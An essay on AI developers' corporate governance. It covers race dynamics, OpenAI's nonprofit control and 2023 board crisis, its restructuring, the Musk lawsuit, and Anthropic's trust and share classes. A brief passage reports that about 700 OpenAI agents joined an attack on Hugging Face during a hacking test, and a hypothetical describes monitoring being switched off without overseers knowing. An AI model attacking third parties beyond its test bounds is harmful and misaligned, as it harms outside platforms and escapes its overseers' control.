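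Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is more useful for judging the effect of listing. He compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew. Since companies may withdraw because they are doing badly, he used swings in the Nasdaq index soon after each application to isolate withdrawals that had little to do with the company. Among companies that listed, the quality of new patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' inventions.

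Investment also seems to depend on when managers can sell their shares. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that growth in research and capital spending slows in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vest. Boards set the vesting dates years earlier, so a sudden lack of good projects is unlikely to explain the slowdown. In a 2013 working version of the paper, research spending grew more slowly under executives at the 75th percentile of vesting than under those at the 25th. The difference was 0.11% of total assets, over a third of the average growth in research spending.

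Most of this evidence suggests that stock markets can lead companies to invest too little for the long term. If anything, frontier developers seem to invest too much. They have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing that will take years to pay off, and investors have encouraged them. A company that cut its research budget to please the market would probably build advanced AI more slowly. The studies support the critics only if safety work resembles the research and maintenance that managers cut when they need better financial results. That is plausible, because the benefits of safety work are distant and hard to see, but none of the studies tested it.

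In a model by Aghion and Stein (2008), managers divide their effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins, depending partly on which the stock market currently rewards. Investors who value a company at about 40 times its sales, as they did Anthropic in November, are mainly paying for growth. A chief executive who wants to please them has a reason to release products quickly, whereas investors who cared more about margins might prefer her to spend less on the race.

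### Races without profit

Governments have raced without any prospect of profit. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were repairing it with its tanks full, killing dozens of people. Their commander had wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. He wanted to please his superiors, and the Soviet Union was competing with the United States.

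American officials now talk about AI in similar terms. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in Lawfare, warned that if America pauses, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, or AI that does not fully share its makers' aims. People who believe this have an e of at least 1, higher than most companies' would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accordingly models the race to AGI as one between two states, although it acknowledges that private developers may also be players.

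A nonprofit can race because of its mission. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to emails from their later lawsuit. They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit later that year, and their wish to protect the public from a rival they distrusted gave it a reason to hurry before it had any investors.

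These examples show that races don't need profit, but profit can make a race worse by attracting more competitors. In the simple model, two governments with an enmity of e = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the prospect of profit attracts three companies with the same enmity, all five competitors choose 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. If every new lab brings its own danger, adding labs may make each one go more slowly, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

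The race to read the human genome shows how a company can speed up a public project. In early 1998 the publicly funded Human Genome Project planned to finish in 2005. That May the scientist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would finish in three years. Within months the public project had moved its deadline to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, and it later brought the draft forward again. An early genome put nobody in danger, and patients probably benefited. The same response would be more worrying if it meant cutting back on safety tests.

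The prospect of profit also attracts money that donors would not have provided, as OpenAI's early finances showed. More money makes AI arrive sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below its critical size. The number of firms has a clearer effect, because dividing the same resources among more of them shifts spending from safety to speed.

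The objection is therefore correct that changing the corporate form would not end the race. If every American AI company became a nonprofit, the government would still worry about China, and many researchers would still want to be first. But the change would remove much of the commercial reward for winning, some of the funding, and probably some of the competitors. How much safer this made the public would depend on whether governments then paid for the work themselves.

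Changing one developer's form would achieve much less than a common rule. When one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Requiring more safety work from everyone also has a limited effect if labs remain free to speed up. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% of computing power to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

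Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of American antitrust law may deter AI developers from cooperating on safety even when the cooperation would be lawful. A joint pause is especially difficult because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Turning developers into nonprofits would not solve this, since antitrust law also covers nonprofits' commercial dealings. Felstead proposes legislation or official guidance to protect genuine safety agreements, which would help both for-profit and nonprofit developers.

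## Nonprofit control: OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that a nonprofit board has controlled for long, so it is the usual example in arguments about whether nonprofits can restrain AI companies. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it reinstated him five days later. A year later OpenAI's leaders tried unsuccessfully to end the nonprofit's control.

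### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that being free from financial obligations would help it focus on benefiting people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, adds that the founders wanted complete control over their work, without a duty to maximise profit. Altman gave another reason in May 2026, when he testified in court that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

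By 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, and one of them, Elon Musk, pushed for a controlling stake in it. Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to this control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Musk also tried repeatedly to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. In September 2017 he told the others in an email that he had "had enough" (Fortune, 2025), and he left the board in February 2018.

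Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in all, more than a quarter of the cash it ever received from donors. OpenAI had no shareholders, but it had come to depend heavily on one donor who wanted to run it. The other founders resisted him and lost his support, and a year after he left the board they turned to investors.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a partnership that could raise money from investors and promise staff a share of the profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and most of the staff moved into it. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower caps for later investors, but declined to tell Fortune (2019) what Microsoft's cap was.

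As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, the cap would affect an investor who put in $10 million only after she had received $1 billion. If her stake earned $3 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect just over $10 billion in total before the nonprofit received any of the excess.

The cap gave investors a reason to be cautious only when they were close to it. Suppose a risky release has an equal chance of doubling the value of a stake or halving it. An investor whose $10 million stake has grown to $200 million would end up with $400 million or $100 million, an average of $250 million, so she would favour the release. If her stake were already worth $900 million, she would end up with $1 billion (because of the cap) or $450 million. The average of $725 million is less than she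 already has, so she would rather wait.

Even this effect would have weakened with time. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases, a $10 million investment could earn at most about $6.2 billion.

The board's legal powers were a more serious constraint on investors. Investors and staff had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its mission statement, ahead of their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about paying out profits.

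The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product, and investors could not vote them out or sue them for neglecting profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

However, the board had no large income and no computing capacity of its own. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

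### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever told these three about his concerns, and at their request he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other.

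On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion that January, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with its mission. The board also explored a merger with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. According to Drew in The Information, Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about the idea, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

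On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had assured everyone at OpenAI of a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

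The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' equity in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. After the dismissal, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering valuing the equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. The tender offer went ahead and closed early in 2024.

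### What the directors had against Altman

Toner did not explain the decision in detail until May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Testifying at trial in 2026, she again described a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to the board's oversight, and said there was "no one single cause". Altman told the same court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

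The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI has never published the full report, and the firm's clients were directors who had taken over as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

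If the review is right, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous product. Its complaint still matters for safety, because directors cannot judge whether a product is dangerous if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

### Why the board gave way

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the events of November 2023 to "superstakeholders", its term for staff and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders but had given equity to people who could do the company far more harm. The article describes this account as speculative.

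The staff had a financial reason to sign the letter. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of equity in the tender offer, for example, would lose that money if the company collapsed, whether or not she had signed. Signing might save the money, and with a job waiting at Microsoft she risked very little. Because signing offered a possible gain at so little risk, the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would have resigned.

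But people loyal to Altman would also have signed, and so would those who wanted OpenAI to survive. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not worried about his equity that weekend, though his lawyer told him not to say how much he thought it was worth. At the trial he said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The article suggests that staff paid only in salaries would prefer stability to risk. If so, they might also have wanted Altman back, because his dismissal had put their jobs in danger.

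The board's silence made the letter easier to sign. Employees had heard that their chief executive was not candid, but they didn't know what he had lied about. The directors may also have found their evidence hard to publish. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved. Murati herself signed the letter. Sutskever later said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. A better-prepared board might have won over some of the staff, or found that its case was too weak.

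Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because it gave the staff somewhere to go together. It also greatly weakened the directors' best reason for holding out. They could still legally refuse to resign and run whatever was left of OpenAI. But Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, and with the staff as well it could have continued the same work under directors who answered to ordinary shareholders. If the directors had let OpenAI collapse, the nonprofit would have lost its influence without stopping the research.

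The board's legal control failed because the staff and the computing capacity could go elsewhere. An ordinary company's directors would also struggle to dismiss a chief executive whom nearly all the staff would follow to a rival, but they could at least expect some shareholders to support them if they had a good case. OpenAI's investors had no duty to the mission and wanted Altman back.

A nonprofit with no investors and no equity-holding staff would have had no tender offer to lose and no supplier with a stake in its profits, but its employees could still have admired their chief executive and accepted jobs elsewhere. OpenAI had roughly this form until 2019, but it was then a laboratory of about 100 people with no important product, and its worst dispute was with a donor. OpenAI's history therefore cannot show whether such a nonprofit could become a frontier developer, or how it would fare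 as one.

In an article for The Economist, which Time quotes, Toner and McCauley argued that without outside oversight, even well-intentioned self-regulation would prove unenforceable, especially under the pressure of huge potential profits. They wanted governments to take an active part.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

The dismissal also alarmed OpenAI's investors. According to Fortune, they told Altman they did not want the nonprofit board to be able to endanger their money again. Fortune reported that in December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control.

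By then much of OpenAI's funding, including its $6.6 billion round of October 2024, depended on a restructuring. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said it could cut its own investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The board relied on this money, so it was under pressure to decide on the plan quickly.

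The plan also raised the difficult question of how much the nonprofit should receive in shares for giving up control. If control was worth $60 billion and the nonprofit received $40 billion, $20 billion would have passed from a charity to private investors. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board rejected the offer, but the bid made a low valuation harder to defend.

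Other opponents thought the nonprofit should not give up control at any price, because money could not replace the power to hold back an unsafe system. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Former staff also joined the Not For Private Gain campaign, which asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan.

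The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI because it was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. A state attorney general can go to court to make a charity use its assets for its stated purpose. Both officials examined the restructuring plan, and on May 5, 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had reached this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two offices.

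OpenAI did not say what the officials would have done if it had not backed down, and it had other reasons to do so, including the risk of losing to Musk in court. Investors still got the ordinary shares they probably cared about most, and the two attorneys general allowed the restructuring, with conditions, in October 2025.

The nonprofit form worked better in this dispute than in November 2023. Staff and investors could not put the same pressure on the attorneys general, who had no equity in OpenAI and did not depend on its computers. In an ordinary company, the directors and shareholders could have approved a similar change without asking anyone responsible for protecting a charitable purpose. But the attorneys general were deciding who should control OpenAI and what should happen to the charity's assets, which outsiders can supervise much more easily than whether OpenAI has tested a model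 for long enough.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in February 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He later accused Microsoft of helping them. To win, he had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could use the money only for a particular purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself.

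In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

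*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. They said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That is well over a thousand times what donors gave in cash. It is good evidence that the charity became richer, but it doesn't show whether the charity kept to its purpose.

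The jury never reached that question, because on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and said that substantial evidence supported it. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

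By August Musk had not formally appealed. A party normally has to wait until the whole case ends before appealing, and the judge had not yet ruled on his request for an immediate final judgment on the charity claims, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk and xAI were still pursuing claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI was fierce. OpenAI had counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business. In July the judge appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported.

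The remaining claims are mainly about competition. Unless an appeal revives the charity claims, a court is unlikely to decide in this case whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Donors to a nonprofit AI developer still cannot be sure that a court would stop it from becoming a business. They would be wise to put any conditions in writing and to sue promptly if the developer breaks them.

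## Public benefit corporations, trusts and special share classes

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since its founding, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. A second body is meant to protect each company's purpose. At OpenAI this is the nonprofit that set up the business in 2019, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose PBC law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives the public no way to make them do so.

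### What Delaware's law requires

The Delaware General Corporation Law sets no weights for the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law permits directors to consider the public, but it does not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to act in its interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as a reason for adding the trust. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion in its first year but might help criminals break into hospitals. Directors who read the test results and discussed them properly would probably be safe from a lawsuit whether they released the model or held it back for a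 year.

Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over their products, so PBC status probably matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so Gadinis thinks the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they believed he was the wrong person to run it. A PBC's directors could have taken that concern into account.

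A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors choose the standards for measuring this. They do not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter requires them to.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is unlisted and worth about $1.25 trillion, so shareholders would need about $25 billion of shares to sue it. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, only a few large investors could have that much. Anthropic is listed, and at its closing price of $126 on December 4, 2026, about 15,900 shares would be enough. Thousands of its employees could qualify once they own their shares outright,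 and so could a safety charity that received a large enough gift of shares. The charity would still have to prove that the directors' decision was indefensible. A hospital that owned no shares could not bring this kind of claim, even if a criminal had used Claude to attack it.

A Delaware PBC can also become an ordinary company if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it, though its charter can set a stricter requirement. xAI, then a Nevada company, dropped its benefit status at least 15 months before the public learned of it. Ordinary companies can become PBCs too. The software developer Veeva Systems went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021.

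### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

OpenAI accepted 20 conditions before the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the most important ones. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. On everything else, including lobbying, they have the ordinary PBC duty to balance shareholders' returns with other interests.

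The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The nonprofit also has a right to information about the company's research and models, and access to its employees.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them. If the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares must be voted in favour for it to pass. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, 83% of the other shares would be enough. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12-month period. Investors could therefore remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

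The two attorneys general can enforce these terms, which makes them much stronger than Delaware's PBC law alone. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it. The company must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, whereas Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years.

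The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's shares become at least ten times as valuable within 15 years. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the restructuring, so if it issued no new shares, it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the prospect of extra shares could bias the safety committee towards speed. The committee's members would not get the money themselves, but they might still want it for the Foundation's charitable work.

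The agreement may change, though the attorneys general could refuse to modify it. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI may ask them to modify the terms if the structure makes it hard for the company to list at a reasonable valuation.

### Has OpenAI complied?

In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found some evidence that the safety committee was using its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. But nobody has disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

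The review was much less reassuring about the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give money away, but it still had no chief executive of its own.

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. According to the review, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The power to halt a release could not have prevented this attack, because the agents were still in testing. The committee could have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but only if it knew about the problem, and OpenAI has not said whether it did.

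OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe, was also out of date. It was written in April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, but it rated its Astra model "critical" for hacking ability without doing so. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework and had slowed its training in the meantime.

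The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. After ten months there was still only Kolter, and every other director served on both boards. OpenAI had added two directors to both, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are large customers of OpenAI. It came closer to meeting the requirement later in September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

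Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring from the start, and much of its criticism rests on what OpenAI has not published. The committee may have helpers whom outsiders don't know about, but OpenAI could settle this by naming them. It could also publish the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security". Without that definition, outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's veto extends.

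### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration document divides control between the trust and the founders. The table combines the accounts in NDTV Profit, thezvi and Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
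| N | Google, Amazon, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It is meant to have five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees.

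The trustees are financially disinterested, but the directors they elect may own shares. One such director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, has 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund that he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings is already so rich that his own shares can hardly sway him.

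Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the votes, which brings the founders' total to about 61%, although they own only about 9% of the company. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the Class F share's 50.1% of the votes. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

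The trust's control of most board seats also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Nasdaq lets such companies opt out of its requirements for a mostly independent board and for independent committees on pay and nominations. Public investors therefore have little say and cannot count on the usual safeguards.

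### How control at Anthropic can change

The trust's majority has been fragile in practice. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates its start to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. In May another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not filled his seat on October 7, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. He could therefore have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors if the other two shareholder-chosen directors supported him and he had no conflict of interest.

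A large enough majority of shareholders could also override the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a supermajority could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. According to Fortune, a Harvard Law School paper nonetheless judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

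After the listing, the power to overrule the trust appears to lie mainly inside the company. The founders and employees can do so together, using their Class F and Class E shares, according to thezvi's reading of the registration document. This protects the trust from a hostile investor, but much less in a dispute where the founders and staff agree with each other, which is when an independent overseer would be most useful.

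The founders' control will end once enough of them have left, because the Class F share then lapses and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. The trust would keep its majority on the board and no longer face a combined vote of founders and staff. thezvi therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but describes it as a good general governance body rather than one designed for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing also provides for a staggered board after the special shares are lost. Only some of the directors would face election each year, so a new majority shareholder could not replace them all at once.

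In the meantime, fewer people could end up controlling the Class F share. If two founders left and the share remained in force, three of the remaining five would control it.

### Who could stop a doubtful release?

Suppose OpenAI has built a model whose test results fall just within its safety thresholds. The Safety and Security Committee doubts the tests, but Sam Altman wants to release the model on Monday. A group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains.

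The committee can still halt the release without a board vote and without proving that the model breaks a rule, but it may struggle to know when it should. If the company sends it a 300-page report on Thursday, a few part-time directors must find the weak test among hundreds of sound ones. They can ask for more time, as Kolter says they have done. But if nobody tells them that a monitoring system was switched off during the tests, they may not think to ask about it.

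If Altman released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss him. The attorneys general could also go to court. Either would probably take days or weeks. OpenAI could then withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with it.

The Foundation's board, not investors, has the power to remove the committee's members from the nonprofit. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also serve on the company's board. As Foundation directors, they must act for the mission, and the attorneys general can intervene if they don't. However, a committee member who wants to stop a $10 billion product has to face colleagues at the next meeting who are responsible for the company's finances. Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be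 dazzled by the potential for profits".

Suppose Anthropic's trustees have the same doubts about a new Claude model. They cannot order Amodei to wait, because the registration document gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and speak to the directors they elected. Those directors are entitled to see the test results, and if all four agree, they can outvote the other three and tell Amodei to hold the model back, and they could also dismiss him.

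It is less clear that the board would get to vote in time. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. If management made the decision itself, the trust's directors would have to learn of the plan and call a meeting before the release.

Amodei would need to persuade only one of the trust's four directors to win the vote 4–3. The trustees could then replace that director, but perhaps not before the release. According to loops, before the listing Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. Letting customers use a model on Anthropic's own computers is not obviously a transfer, so this rule might not have covered such a release.

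Amodei cannot remove the trustees or their directors by himself, and the founders' 50.1% does not allow it either. If thezvi is right about the combined vote, Amodei would need the support of three other founders and enough of the staff. He might well get it if the trust had just dismissed him, as OpenAI's staff rallied to Altman after his dismissal in November 2023.

OpenAI's arrangement looks better for stopping a single dangerous model, because its overseers can veto the release. Anthropic's would have to replace directors, which is slower. Anthropic's arrangement would work better against a chief executive who repeatedly misled his overseers, because its overseers are more independent of the people they oversee. Most of OpenAI's overseers would have to judge somewho sits beside them on both boards. Neither arrangement would help much if the overseers learned of the danger too late.

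### Do these structures change anything?

Weiss (2026) argues that unusual structures add little and may deter capital and talent. Some evidence supports the claim about capital. OpenAI's board complained in 2024 that investors wanted a more conventional company, and some investors made their money conditional on a restructuring.

Investors seem to mind limits on their profits much more than limits on their votes. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised billions in November 2026 without giving shareholders control, although they might have sold their shares at a higher price if their structures had been simpler.

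The claim about talent looks weaker. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years while the trust existed. Probably few people joined because of the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, but some may have seen the trust as a sign that the company took safety seriously. An unusual structure could still drive staff away if its overseers dismissed popular managers or blocked products that people had spent years building.

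Maroussia Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, shares Weiss's doubts about what these structures achieve, but worries more about the public than about investors. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, compares Google's ordinary company with OpenAI's successive forms and Anthropic's PBC and trust. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when their mission conflicts with financial interest, partly because the rising cost of training and running AI forces them to raise money.

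The delays that OpenAI's committee requested count against the strongest version of this conclusion, because a committee with no power over the company would have had more trouble getting them. Lévesque could reply that the delays may have been short and cost OpenAI little, or that they protected its reputation and so its profits. Settling this would require knowing what the delays cost. Comparing three companies also cannot easily separate the effects of structure and competition, since all three face the same rivals. If they behave alike, their structures may be ineffective, or competitive pressure may be too strong for any structure that one company adopts alone.

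The Harvard Law Review's account of "amoral drift" gives a more specific reason for doubt. It attributes the defeat of OpenAI's old board to staff and suppliers with a financial stake. By this account, Anthropic has guarded mainly against the wrong people. Its special shares leave outside shareholders almost powerless, but its staff hold most of their wealth in the company and have votes. Google and Amazon have no general votes, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing power. A trust that dismissed Amodei would have to worry about the staff and both suppliers.

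One reply is that Anthropic's arrangement makes such a confrontation less likely. The founders cannot lose control to impatient investors, so they have less reason to drop a safety measure to protect the share price. This is a good reply if the founders are cautious, but if they stopped being cautious, the same shares would protect them from investors who wanted more caution.

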